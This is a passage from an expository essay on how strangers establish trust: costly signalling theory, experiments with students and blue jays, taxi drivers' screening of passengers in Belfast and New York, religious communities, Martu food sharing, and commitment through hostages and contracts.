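Przepiorka and Diekmann's explanation is that people trusted one another too much to begin with. Short-term trustees honoured trust 33 to 41 percent of the time, although cheating paid them twice as much, and long-term trustees did so 82 to 93 percent of the time. Once expensive cards were available, a cheap card looked suspicious, so trustees had to buy expensive ones to get trust they would otherwise have got for nothing. Trusters earned slightly more, trustees earned considerably less, and the total fell. The design also favoured the theory in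 one respect, because short-term trustees had only one game in which to cheat and so no dishonest trustee could plan over several games.

The driver's figures show the same pattern. Suppose each honest person gives up 1 to send a signal that keeps out every robber. If 90 of every 100 people are honest, the driver gains only 30 from the signal, while the honest passengers lose 90 in total for rides they were already getting. If only 40 are honest, the driver would carry nobody without the signal, so it leaves both her and the honest passengers better off.

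### From the peacock's train to the cost of cheating

Biologists came to costly signals through a different puzzle, which was why peacocks and other male animals carry ornaments that seem to endanger them. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi suggested that the danger makes the ornaments informative, because a male who survives with such a handicap must be of high quality. He later extended this "handicap principle" to all animal communication, and argued that signals have to be wasteful to be reliable.

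Many biologists doubted that natural selection could favour waste, but most changed their minds after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 of males who advertise to females. In the model, a given increase in display reduces a poor-quality male's fitness more than a high-quality male's. High-quality males therefore display more, and females can judge males' quality by their displays. Grafen concluded that Zahavi's handicap principle was right, and textbooks adopted it.

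Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. Males in the model waste nothing, since each invests in his display the amount that serves him best. A low-quality male stays honest because he would lose more by exaggerating than he would gain in matings. This is a cost of cheating, and honest males need not bear an equal cost.

A signal separates honest from dishonest types when it costs the dishonest type more than he would gain and the honest type less than he would gain. The honest type's cost can be zero, or negative if he enjoys sending the signal. If a photograph costs a robber 5, which is more than he would gain, and costs an honest passenger nothing, the driver can rely on it completely. Honest people bear a high cost only when the act that is costly for cheats is also costly for them.

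Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove this for signals that can vary by degrees, such as the begging of a chick. Let *a* be the amount of food the chick asks for, *B*(*a*) the benefit of getting it, and *T*(*a*) the effect that the begging itself has on the chick's fitness. In the simpler version of the model, fitness is *B*(*a*) + *T*(*a*). The chick is honest if it does best by asking for the amount *a** that its parent would want to give, which requires:

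*B*′(*a**) + *T*′(*a**) = 0 and *B*″(*a**) + *T*″(*a**) < 0

The first condition means that the benefit of asking for slightly more equals the loss from begging harder. The second means that the chick does worse if it asks for a little more or a little less. Neither condition includes *T*(*a**), the loss an honest chick incurs by begging. Adding a constant to *T* raises or lowers this loss without changing either condition, so an honest signal can carry a loss of any size, or even a benefit. The same holds in a second version, where the two effects multiply.

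Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, build a wider theory on this result. They attribute honesty to trade-offs, where more of one good thing means less of another, that differ between honest and dishonest signallers. The difference can lie in the benefit instead of the cost. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a full one, so equally costly begging may be worthwhile only for the hungry chick. An honest passenger who expects ten rides is in a similar position to the hungry chick.

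They also argue that the evidence counts against the handicap principle. Studies of the peacock's train, deer antlers and begging calls have failed to find the costs it predicts. Some researchers did find that an honest display took a lot of energy, but to show that the energy made it honest, they would also have needed to know what a cheat would have lost by producing the same display.

### What defenders of costly signals reply

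*A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) starts from traits that animals had before those traits became signals. If higher-quality individuals already do best with a larger version of some trait, its size is a cue to quality, and the model predicts that the cue will stay honest when it becomes a signal.

How costly the signal becomes depends on the strength of that original link. The University of Oxford's *Why do some organisms have such bizarre and extravagant traits* explains that a strong link makes it too costly for a low-quality individual to fake a high-quality signal. High-quality individuals then have little need to exaggerate, so the signal can stay inconspicuous and cost almost nothing. Where the link is weak, they have to exaggerate to stand out, and the result may be something like a peacock's train. On this view, the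 same general theory explains both low-cost and extravagant signals.

This reply gives up the claim that every honest signal must be costly, but keeps costly signals as one outcome of the theory. Both sides think that the cost of faking keeps signals honest, so they disagree less than the language of the dispute suggests. They still differ mainly over whether extravagant displays should be called "handicaps" and whether waste explains anything about them. The critics have the better argument about whether honest signalling must be costly, since the proof shows that it need not be.

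In *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, Beecher defends the older view by pointing out that receivers can insist on signals that benefit them, even if those signals are costly to the sender. For example, a female may ignore any male who does not sing, although singing may attract predators. Penn and Számadó (2021), in *Animal Communication and Language*, answer that biologists should reject the handicap principle instead of modifying it. Beecher's point explains why males sing despite the cost, but not why a low-quality male cannot sing just as well. For that, the song would have to cost him more or benefit him less than it does a better male.

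If the handicap principle were right, the driver should look for strangers who had gone to great expense. But if honesty depends on the cost of cheating, she learns little from a stranger's expense and needs to know what the same signal would have cost a robber.

### Tests with students and blue jays

The costs of animal signals are hard to change in the wild, so researchers have set up games in which they control the costs. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had 196 students in Budapest play one. A computer assigned each signaller high or low quality, which only the signaller knew. The signaller chose between two meaningless symbols, and a receiver then decided whether to give the signaller a resource. Signallers of either quality earned 1,200 forints if they got it. The receiver earned 1,200 for giving it to a high-quality signaller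 or refusing it to a low-quality one.

In some games, the researchers made both symbols cost the same. In others, the "high-intensity" symbol cost every signaller 1,500 more than the other symbol. In the rest, it cost a low-quality signaller 1,500 more but a high-quality signaller only 200 more, so only the high-quality signaller could profit from using it.

| Extra cost of the high-intensity signal | Honest signals | Receivers' correct decisions |
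|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 for both types | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

Within each of these arrangements, the researchers also varied whether the high-intensity signal cost high-quality signallers money, was free, or paid them a small sum. Signals were honest 60, 57 and 59 percent of the time respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. The results fit the theory that the cost of cheating matters and go against the prediction that only expensive signals will be honest.

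Even when the high-intensity signal paid high-quality signallers 100 forints, the other symbol would have paid them 300, so they still gave up 200 to send it. A defender of the handicap principle could call that a cost, which slightly weakens the test. The experiment shows that honest signalling depends on the difference in price between the two symbols, not on the price of either one, but it does not show that people will signal honestly when honesty involves no sacrifice.

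The separation was also far from complete. In the last rounds of the most favourable games, about 65 percent of high-quality signallers used the high-intensity signal, while more than 90 percent of low-quality signallers avoided it. Receivers gave the resource to 80 percent of those who sent the high-intensity signal and to more than a third of those who did not. A correct decision rate of 58 percent is modest for a game in which signallers had clear reasons to separate. Both types also had the same amount to gain, whereas the robber has twice as much to gain as the honest passenger.

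Polnaszek and Stephens, in *Why not lie?*, ran a comparable experiment with pairs of blue jays in neighbouring cages. One bird, the sender, saw a light that showed which of two states applied, then hopped onto one of two perches. The other bird could not see the light but could watch the sender before choosing its own perch. In one version, both birds got food when the second bird's choice matched the state. In the other, the sender did better if the second bird made one particular choice, whatever the state. The researchers made signalling take more effort by making the sender fly back and forth before it could use the signalling perch.

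Senders were consistently honest when the birds' interests agreed, whether or not signalling required extra flights. When their interests conflicted, senders often deceived their partners if signalling required no extra flights, but did so much less if it required them.

Számadó and Penn, in *Why does costly signalling evolve?*, admire the experiment but deny that it supports the handicap principle. The second bird could not see the flights, so the waste itself gave it no information. They also set out the conditions for honesty in the game. If a true signal can gain the sender 1 and a false one can gain it *g*, a signal that costs *c* is honest when:

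*g* < *c* < 1

These are the two separating conditions again, with the same cost *c* for honest and dishonest senders. They can hold in the jays' game because the researchers gave truthful senders more to gain than liars. In a single taxi ride, liars have more to gain, so no value of *c* would satisfy both conditions. Számadó and Penn add that if the researchers had imposed the flights only on liars, honest birds would not have had to make them and the system would still have been honest. They also question how much we can learn from trained birds about how signals evolve.

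In their response, *Why are signals reliable?*, Polnaszek and Stephens (2015) try to reconcile the two sides. They argue that signal costs are only sometimes necessary for honesty, which fits what the jays did.

### Costly signals that work only for a while

A costly signal can also support cooperation without separating honest individuals from dishonest ones, at least until defectors start exploiting it. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) simulated 1,800 individuals who met in random pairs and could send any of 100 signals. Each signal had a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5 that was the same for everyone. Individuals inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a rule about which signals to reward with cooperation. Those with higher payoffs had more offspring.

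In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. A signal that persuades a partner to cooperate therefore brings a cooperator 3 more and a defector 4 more. As with the taxi, the defector gains more from being believed, and a signal that costs at most 0.5 will not deter him.

Some cooperation still survived, through a cycle like the one that follows a secret handshake. Players benefit from cooperating with the senders of a rare signal until defectors adopt it, and then another signal replaces it. Defection remained more common than cooperation, and in most meetings one player cooperated while the other defected. A signal's frequency depended more on the cooperation it currently attracted, net of its cost, than on the cost alone.

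To find out what kept cooperation going, Abolhasani and colleagues wrote simplified equations that left out any link between the signals individuals send and the signals they reward. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then died out. It returned when they added a bonus for sending rare signals and cooperating with others who sent them. Because they assumed this bonus rather than deriving it, the equations show that protecting rare signals would be enough to sustain some cooperation, but not how large the protection really is.

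Cooperation was more common when individuals dealt only with four fixed neighbours, because groups of neighbours could share a signal for some time before defectors invaded. Cooperation became almost universal in a stag hunt, a game in which a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too. The population then settled on cheap signals and kept them, because nobody could gain by sending one and then defecting.

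## Costly signals in taxis and religious communities

A taxi driver who misreads a passenger can lose her life, while a student or a blue jay that misreads a signal in an experiment loses only a little money or food. The driver therefore has far more reason to work out which signals a robber could fake. For *Streetwise* (2005), the sociologists Gambetta and Hamill went to Belfast and New York to find out whether drivers choose passengers as signalling theory predicts. The payoffs in the driver example come from their book, where they are also only illustrative.

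### Two dangerous cities

According to American figures from the 1990s, taxi drivers were sixty times as likely as the average worker to be murdered at work. In New York, at least 250 drivers of livery cabs, which customers normally order by telephone, were murdered between 1990 and May 2002. Robbers were the main threat there. Belfast drivers were more afraid of sectarian killers, who had murdered many of the seventeen drivers killed since 1972. In December 2000, Trevor Kell, a Protestant driver, was killed after responding to a bogus call.

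Gambetta and Hamill spent twenty weeks in Belfast in 2001. They interviewed 45 drivers and dispatchers, 40 ordinary customers, ten honest customers who looked like trouble, and 13 people who had posed as good customers in order to rob a driver or run off without paying. They also sat in dispatch offices, rode with drivers on their shifts and searched thirty years of newspapers. Their research in New York went less well. Many of the 63 drivers they spoke to were suspicious of them or knew little English, and 13 of the 45 interviews with Hispanic drivers were too poor to analyse. They did not manage to trace anyone arrested for attacking a driver in either city.

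### What drivers look for

According to the list that Möllering (2006) takes from the book, drivers preferred older passengers to younger ones, women to men, white people to black people and the wealthy to the poor. They preferred one passenger to several, and calm, candid people to agitated or shifty ones. They also preferred passengers they knew to strangers, and people who telephoned for a taxi to people who hailed one. Catholic and Protestant drivers in Belfast each favoured their own group, as did Spanish-speaking drivers in New York.

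Many of these features would be hard for a robber to fake. A middle-aged woman looks like one without effort, but a young man would find it very hard to imitate her, so her appearance meets both conditions for a separating signal. A smile, a business suit or a skullcap alone did not reassure drivers, because any criminal could put one on. The suit was more reassuring if its wearer came from a business address, as was the skullcap if he was leaving a synagogue.

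Local knowledge could also reverse the meaning of a sign. Möllering mentions that Belfast drivers distrusted anyone sober on a Saturday night and that, although drivers generally preferred women, teenage girls were among the passengers New York drivers dreaded most.

Drivers relied on several signs together because few signs were reliable alone. To see how this helps, suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 people who hail a driver are honest and the rest are robbers, and that any given sign of honesty is shown by 80 percent of honest people and 40 percent of robbers.

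| Signs she requires | Honest people who show them | Robbers who show them | Chance that such a person is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| Two | 12.8 | 12.8 | 50% |
| Three | 10.2 | 5.1 | 67% |

With her usual payoffs, the driver needs the chance that a passenger is honest to be above one half, so she should insist on three signs. But almost half of honest passengers lack at least one of the three, and she would turn them away. The calculation also assumes that a robber who fakes one sign is no more likely to fake the next. A careful robber who buys a suit will probably also wait on a respectable street, so she learns less from the third sign than from the first.

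### Testing a stranger's story

A driver who was still in doubt could probe for more information before or after the passenger got in. In Belfast, a man who asked for a particular club often gave away his religion. If the driver suspected that the passenger was lying, he could test him on things that only a genuine customer was likely to know. An impostor would have to learn what a local man already knew. Passengers could test drivers in the same way, so drivers avoided asking for directions in the other side's districts because the question would have exposed them as outsiders.

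Robbers adapted to what drivers wanted. Experienced drivers stop at well-lit corners rather than in dark alleys, so experienced passengers wait at those corners, and robbers learn to do the same. Drivers preferred telephone bookings, but the men who killed Kell had booked by telephone. Government inspectors in Belfast posed as passengers to catch unlicensed drivers. The researchers themselves found drivers to interview by ordering taxis from places such as libraries and colleges, then explaining their purpose during the ride. They were harmless, as the drivers had judged, but someone dangerous could have called from a library just as easily.

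Since some deceptions are undetectable, drivers also prepared for mistakes in judging passengers. Belfast drivers, many of whom had a paramilitary past, acted tough to deter attackers. New York drivers, who were mostly immigrants, carried little cash and gave robbers what they asked for. Carrying little cash now protects drivers less. In *Rideshare drivers are raising awareness about a string of robberies*, Harfmann (2025) reports that thieves got into ride-hailing cars, took the driver's phone and demanded transfers through payment apps. The drivers' federation counted 22 such robberies in eight weeks, and one driver lost $7,000.

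### Honest people with the wrong cues

Taxi drivers in New York sometimes passed by young black men who would have been good customers. Gambetta and Hamill expected such people to put more effort into signalling. In their examples, the black academic Lawrence Otis Graham bought a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* and waved it at taxis, and black footballers in London sent white friends to hail cabs at night. An honest man might also cover a tattoo, or carry his leather jacket over his arm to show that it hides no weapon. A robber could do the same, so these steps prove little, but they may persuade a driver to stop long enough to hear something more convincing.

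Some distrust of passengers is simply mistaken. Gambetta and Hamill describe a widespread but false belief in Northern Ireland that Catholics have eyes set closer together. A driver can also rely on a trait unrelated to danger, such as a star sign. Better information would change her mind in both cases. A driver who is too trusting learns of her mistake when she is robbed, but one who is too suspicious doesn't stop for the people she wrongly fears, so she never finds out that they are harmless. Other drivers can't correct her if they share her belief.

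Accurate beliefs can be almost as hard on honest people as false ones. In the earlier case, the driver fears murder and stops only if the chance of honesty is above 99 percent. If 99.5 percent of one group of hailers are honest and 98.5 percent of another (these figures are also invented), and she knows nothing else about them, she picks up everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. For every 1,000 people she refuses, she avoids 15 robbers and leaves behind 985 honest passengers, even though her inference is sound and the groups differ by only one percentage point.

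Real drivers were less mechanical than this. The Times Literary Supplement's *Entry Points* reports that drivers usually needed at least two or three bad signs before they refused anyone, and that race was not the most important one. Gambetta and Hamill therefore argue that drivers who take race into account are no more guilty of racism than they are of sexism for preferring women. This defence is weaker than it looks, because race can decide the matter even if no driver refuses a passenger because of race alone. A young black man starts with three of the unfavourable features on the drivers' list, one more than a young white man in the same clothes.

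The law in New York and Washington treats these refusals as discrimination. Texas Public Radio's *Apps Make Googly Eyes At Riders Tired Of Being Snubbed By Cabbies* (2014) reports that both cities have strict penalties for them, yet some investigations found drivers routinely passing black and brown customers. Reason (2012) reports that the actor Danny Glover filed a complaint in New York in 1999, and that a television programme found the same behaviour ten years later when it had a black man and a white man hail cabs. In 2010 the head of the New York drivers' federation, through which Gambetta and Hamill had met most of their New York drivers, openly encouraged racial profiling.

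*The Supply Side of Discrimination* uses records of millions of Boston taxi trips from 2010 to 2015. When the share of black, Asian or female residents in an area was one percentage point higher, drivers' working hours there responded 5 to 7 percent less to a rise in local earnings. The study attributes this mainly to drivers' assumptions about these groups, not dislike of them. The effect shrank as drivers gained experience, which suggests some of the assumptions were wrong or too crude. But that experience taught drivers where they could earn money, and it may not correct their fears about safety in the same way, because a driver who avoids a perceived danger doesn't learn whether it was real.

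### What interviews cannot show

Gambetta and Hamill's interviews provide good evidence of how drivers reason. In Belfast and New York, two very different cities, drivers discounted signs that were easy to fake and looked for signs that were hard to fake, although many attributed their choices to gut feeling. Möllering points out that James Henslin, who drove a cab in St Louis for a study published in 1968, had already found drivers judging passengers by age, sex, ethnicity, neighbourhood and sobriety. These habits are therefore not peculiar to Belfast and New York, but the judgments may still be inaccurate, since drivers in all three cities could share the same stereotypes.

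Measuring drivers' accuracy would require knowing what the rejected passengers would have done. Drivers rarely find this out, and no researcher could ask them to stop for people they believe to be dangerous. A long safe record is weak evidence of accuracy. A New York driver might carry over 7,000 new people a year. If one hailer in 50,000 were a violent robber, a driver who stopped for everyone would still average about seven years between attacks. Researchers also could not interview drivers who were killed by passengers they had misjudged.

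Gambetta and Hamill acknowledge that their method does not properly test the theory. They considered showing drivers photographs of possible passengers, but a wrong answer would have had no consequences for the driver, and drivers would have wanted to know the time, the place and whether there was a football match that night. They also considered a game in which drivers would lose money for mistakes, but it would have left out everything drivers know about their streets.

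In *Sharing the knowledge*, Harman doubts that all the drivers' stories were true and says Belfast's taxis were safer than the book suggests, because the gangs that took protection money from drivers also beat customers who cheated the drivers. Harman offers no figures. If Harman is right, the threat of a beating protected some Belfast drivers more than their judgement of strangers did.

Möllering objects to the theory itself. Drivers remained uncertain even after seeing several signs together, and they told the researchers that they tried not to think about some of the risks. In Möllering's view, reading signs is a way to manage risk, while trust is the leap of faith a person makes when prediction can go no further. This may well describe how stopping for a stranger feels, but we cannot tell from the interviews whether a driver made a leap of faith or followed the acceptance rule, taking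 a small remaining risk because the fare was worth it.

### Religious rules as a longer test

A robber can wear a skullcap for an evening, but to pass as observant among observant Jews he would have to know the prayers, keep the dietary laws and attend services every week for years. The anthropologist William Irons argued that religion helps people cooperate because it is a hard-to-fake sign of commitment to a community. Its practices take a long time to learn, and members perform many of them where others can watch.

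The economist Laurence Iannaccone asked why strict churches often thrive while demanding so much. In his account, members of a congregation benefit from one another's effort and enthusiasm, so a half-hearted member takes more than he gives. Odd clothing, forbidden foods and limits on outside friendships make membership unattractive to such people. They also lead those who do join to put more time and effort into the group, because a man whose dress and diet set him apart finds it harder to enjoy himself elsewhere. This second effect doesn't depend on signaling, since it would occur even if everyone already knew his motives.

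A one-time initiation can keep out free riders when a permanent rule that burdens everyone equally cannot. Suppose a committed member would gain 3 units a year from a community for 20 years, while a free rider would gain 5 a year by avoiding the work, but would be expelled after four years. An initiation with a burden between 20 and 60 units, their total gains, keeps out only the free rider. A rule with a burden of 2 units a year does not, because the free rider still gains 3 a year and the committed member gains only 1. A permanent rule can separate them only if it is less of a burden to the committed member. The anthropologist Richard Sosis suggested that belief has this effect, since someone who thinks God wants him to fast finds fasting less of a burden than a sceptic would.

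### American communes

Nineteenth-century American communes offer a rough test, because hundreds tried to live by shared labour and many soon collapsed. In a 2000 paper, Sosis compared 200 of them. Twenty years after their founding, 39 percent of the religious communes were still going, compared with only 6 percent of the secular ones.

In 2003, Sosis and Eric Bressler examined what 83 communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, had required of their members. They counted restrictions on such things as alcohol, meat, dress, possessions, sexual relations and contact with outsiders. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many of these demands as secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more also lasted longer, but the number of demands made no clear difference to how long secular communes lasted.

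The result for religious communes fits Irons's argument, but a commune's long life could explain its many rules rather than the reverse, since a commune that lasts for decades has more time to add rules and leaves better records of them. Survival is also an indirect measure of cooperation, because a commune whose members work hard can still fail through debt or a fire. The secular communes are a bigger difficulty for the theory, because if giving up alcohol shows commitment, it should do so in secular communes as well as religious ones. Secular communes made fewer demands, which leaves less variation in which to find an effect. But a sacrifice may also hold a group together only when its members consider it sacred, and a theory about costs alone does not explain that.

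### An experiment in the kibbutzim

Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle measured cooperation more directly in Israeli kibbutzim, communities founded on shared property and labour. Some are religious and most are secular. Two members of the same kibbutz, anonymous to each other, each decided how much to take from an envelope holding 100 shekels. If their requests totalled more than 100, neither got anything. Otherwise each received their own request, and the researchers increased the remainder by half and divided it equally between the two members.

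If both players took nothing, each received 75 shekels, compared with 50 if each took half. But as long as the total taken stayed within 100, each extra shekel a player took reduced his share of the remainder by only 0.75, so he gained 0.25 and his partner lost 0.75.

Members of religious kibbutzim took less than members of secular ones, after the researchers allowed for other differences between them. Religious men accounted for most of this gap. They took less than religious women, and those who attended synagogue most often took the least. Attendance made no such difference among religious women, and in the secular kibbutzim men and women behaved alike. To explain this, Sosis and Ruffle note that Orthodox men are expected to pray in a group three times a day, while the main rituals required of women take place largely in private.

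This is what signalling theory predicts if public prayer shows other people who can be relied on. The players were anonymous, so the men who took little could not have been trying to impress their partners. But a player may also take little because he fears that the total will exceed 100, so his restraint may reflect what he expects of his partner as well as his own goodwill. The game also could not show whether anyone uses synagogue attendance to decide whom to trust. Eleanor Power found relevant evidence in villages in southern India, where people who worshipped regularly or took part in demanding public rituals had a better reputation among their neighbours, both for devotion and for qualities such as generosity.

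### Whether strict groups select their members or change them

Men who pray together three times a day may cooperate because prayer has shown them who is committed, because they have grown fond of one another, or because they feel that God is watching them. Strict rules might also drive away the half-hearted, even if no one studies anyone else's behaviour. All these explanations predict that more demanding groups will be more cooperative, so comparing groups cannot distinguish between them.

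Joseph Henrich proposed another way sacrifice could support cooperation in 2009. People who learn from others risk being misled by someone who does not believe what he says, so they should pay attention to whether he acts on it. A man who says that a strange mushroom is safe is more convincing if he eats one. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays, and argued that children and newcomers come to hold a faith more deeply when they see believers make sacrifices for it. If helping one another is part of the faith, cooperation spreads with it. This differs from Irons's account, in which observers use the sacrifice to learn about the person who makes it.

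Henrich's account explains the communes somewhat better, since a secular commune that banned meat may have had no strong shared belief for the sacrifice to pass on. Power's villagers fit signalling better, because they drew conclusions about particular neighbours. The two processes could easily operate together, and Iannaccone had already combined selection with a change in members' incentives. To separate them, researchers would need to follow the same people from before they joined a group. The rules are selecting cooperative people if new members are already unusually cooperative when they arrive, and the group is changing them if they become more cooperative over the years. Only selection would help a taxi driver, who has a few seconds to decide.

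### Showing that you value someone

The Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert, signal a more personal kind of commitment. Women hunt small animals and share the meat at a common hearth. A hunter first divides her catch with her hunting partner, and then each hands out portions until everyone present has about the same amount. Better hunters therefore give away a larger share of their catch, and they get no extra meat in return. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, report that women who share more generously tend to hunt with other generous women. The women say sharing also brings *pukurrpa*, the happiness and trust of living in a close group, in which a woman can leave her children with a friend while she hunts.

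Barclay and colleagues propose that sharing shows how much the giver values the people who receive the meat. Let *V* be the weight she puts on another woman's welfare compared with her own, so that 1 means equal concern, 0 means indifference and a negative number means hostility. Suppose the other woman must decide whether to trust her with a child. If nobody trusts anybody, both get 0. If the minder honours the trust, both get *R*. If she betrays it, perhaps by falling asleep, she gets *T* and the mother gets *S*. Counting the mother's welfare at *V*, the minder honours the trust when:

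*V* > (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*)

If *R* is 1, *T* is 2 and *S* is −1, she must care about the mother at least half as much as about herself. The mother can see a gift but not *V*. Suppose the minder first gives her meat that is worth 1 to the mother, and loses 2.1 by doing so. A woman who is indifferent to the mother would gain only 2 by winning her trust and betraying it, which is less than 2.1, so she does not give the meat. A woman whose *V* is 0.8 gains 1 for herself by honouring the trust. She also counts 0.8 of the 2 that the mother gets from the meat and the childcare, which brings her total to 2.6. This is more than 2.1, so she gives the meat.

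In money or effort alone, the cheat gains more from being trusted than the honest woman does, just as the robber gains more than the honest passenger in the taxi. But the honest woman gains more overall because she counts the mother's gains partly as her own. Unlike gifts that show patience, this kind of signal can work even if the two women never meet again after the child is safely home. It would not help the taxi driver, since even an honest passenger has no particular reason to care about her.

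In this example, the giver gives up more than the recipient gains. The model also allows for gifts that are worth nothing to the recipient, but these work less well. With the same payoffs, a woman whose *V* is 0.8 would give up at most 1.8 for a useless gift, while an indifferent woman would still give up as much as 2. A useless gift can distinguish them only if betrayal is less tempting. The model also predicts that costly generosity will be more common where people must sometimes cooperate with rivals, because they then have to prove that they are not hostile.

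Barclay and colleagues built their model with the Martu in mind, so its fit with Martu sharing is not an independent test. They suggest the model may explain why women give up more to share small game than men do. People have strong reasons to shirk when minding children or gathering firewood, but men have little reason to shirk on the kangaroo hunts where they cooperate. Other explanations are possible. A generous hunter may simply attract partners who want a fair share of the meat. Some of the people around the hearth are also presumably her relatives, whom she would have reason to feed even if nobody drew any conclusion from it.

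## Binding oneself with hostages, contracts and emotions

A commitment changes what a person will do, whereas a costly signal is evidence of something already true of him, such as that he is patient or devout. Suppose each passenger must leave a deposit with the taxi company before the ride, and loses it if he robs the driver. Robbing her is worth 3 more to a robber than paying, so if the deposit is worth more than 3 to him, he does better to pay, and she can stop even for a man she knows to be a robber.

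The deposit does not help her tell honest passengers from robbers, because both will leave one. If 40 of every 100 people who hail her are honest and 60 are robbers, all 100 behave once they have left a deposit, and she makes 300. If she could instead identify every robber and turn them all away, she would make only 120. The robbers are better off too, since each gets a peaceful ride worth 1 instead of walking home. The company has to hold the deposit, because a robber could take back anything he handed to the driver.

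### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, showed that people can gain by giving up some of their own freedom. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would be $2,000 worse off than if he walked away, so the seller cannot hope for more than $16,000.

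The bet works only if the seller knows about it and nobody can undo it. Schelling points out that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. The third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he has reason to accept. A deposit is just as weak if the robber can talk its holder into giving it back.

The buyer's bet takes money from the seller, but a binding promise can benefit both sides. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money. In his most extreme case, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would promise to keep quiet, and may mean it, but he has no way to bind himself. One desperate solution is for him to do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could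 then expose him if he talked.

Contracts bind people when a court can tell who broke them and can make that person pay. Schelling gives cases where one of these conditions fails, such as a contractor with no assets to pay damages, or a voter who sells his vote in a secret ballot. The parties to a long contract also cannot foresee everything. The economist Oliver Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, quotes a 32-year agreement to supply coal to a power company. The two firms promised to correct any unfairness that arose later, and to go to arbitration if they could not agree within 60 days. A contract would add little to the driver's safety, because the law already forbids robbery and the difficulty is finding the robber afterwards.

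A person who cannot make a binding promise is sometimes safer for it. The secret ballot stops a voter from selling his vote, but it also protects him from anyone who would bully him into voting a certain way. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock system. Similarly, if the taxi driver's takings drop into a safe that she cannot open, and a sign says so, a robber gains little by threatening her. Once he expects less than 1 from a robbery, he too would rather have the ride.

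### Deposits that are too small or too large

Social scientists use the word "hostage" for anything a person stands to lose by cheating. In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the sociologist Werner Raub (2009) sets out a simple model in which the trustee decides whether to post a hostage before the other player decides whether to trust him. Trusting him is safe if the hostage is worth more to him than the extra he would gain by cheating, which is why the robber's deposit must exceed 3.

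A hostage can bind someone even if the other party never holds it. Raub describes an employer who would like to train a new employee but fears that he will take his new skills elsewhere. If the employee buys a house near the office, the house serves as a hostage, because leaving for a distant job would mean the expense and upheaval of another move.

The simple model implies that a trustee would post a hostage of any value, since he never means to lose it. Raub finds this implausible, so a fuller version of the model allows a trustee to lose the hostage even when he behaves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a passenger who behaves still has a one in ten chance of losing his deposit, perhaps through a dispute over the fare. Suppose also that the driver knows the size of the deposit and that 40 of every 100 people are honest.

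| Deposit | Honest passenger | Robber | Driver's gain per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Would ride and pay | Would ride and rob her | 0, because she stops for nobody |
| 5 | Rides and pays | Rides and pays | 300 |
| 12 | Rides and pays | Stays away | 120 |
| 25 | Stays away | Stays away | 0 |

With a deposit of 12, a passenger who behaves loses 1.2 on average. A peaceful ride is worth only 1 to the robber but 2 to the honest man, so only the honest man will accept these terms. The large deposit is therefore a separating signal, but the driver earns less from it than from the smaller deposit that makes everyone behave.

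In Raub's fuller model, a hostage can reveal a trustee's type only if posting it burdens a reliable trustee less than an unreliable one. The employee's house may meet this condition. Someone who expects a better offer elsewhere would weaken his bargaining position by settling near his present job, so buying the house suggests that he expects no such offer.

A hostage can also compensate its holder. Suppose there are no accidents and the driver receives a deposit of 2 after a robbery. The robber still robs her, because he keeps 2 after losing the deposit and would get only 1 by paying. But her loss falls from 3 to 1, so by the acceptance rule she can stop if more than 25 percent of people are honest. If 40 percent are honest, she makes 60 from every 100 people. The experiments Raub reviews suggest that compensation strongly affects trust.

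### The temptation to keep the hostage

If the hostage is valuable to the person who receives it, she has a reason to keep it. The person who gives it then has to trust her, even though she no longer has to trust him. Suppose the driver decides whether a passenger has forfeited a cash deposit of 5, and will never see him again. She gains 5 by claiming that he misbehaved. An honest passenger who expects this will walk home rather than pay 5 for a ride worth 2.

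Williamson describes this danger in business. A supplier may need to buy a machine that is useful only for serving one customer. Suppose the machine costs 30 and making the goods costs another 50. The customer agrees to pay 80 for the goods, or to forfeit 30 if he cancels. The supplier breaks even either way, and the customer takes the goods whenever they are worth more to him than the 50 they cost to make. But the supplier might provoke him into cancelling, or find a technicality that lets her keep the 30. She might also take the 30 after spending much less than that on the machine.

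One remedy is to offer something that only its owner values. Williamson imagines a king who has to give up one of his two daughters as a hostage and loves them equally. He should send the ugly one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. He would hate to lose her just as much as her sister, so he is equally deterred from cheating. Similarly, a passenger might leave his house keys with the taxi company instead of cash.

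But if the other side cheats, a hostage that is useless to the holder does not compensate the holder, who also has little reason to carry out the threat to harm it. If a king gives his daughter as a hostage and then breaks his word, harming her will not repair the damage, so he may gamble that nobody will harm her. The best holder is often a third party whose business depends on treating both sides fairly. Raub adds that two parties who could each cheat may exchange hostages, so that both have something to lose.

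Binding oneself is risky even when nobody can seize the hostage. An employee who has bought a house near the office cannot easily leave if the employer breaks promises about training or goes bankrupt.

### When a commitment is hard to see

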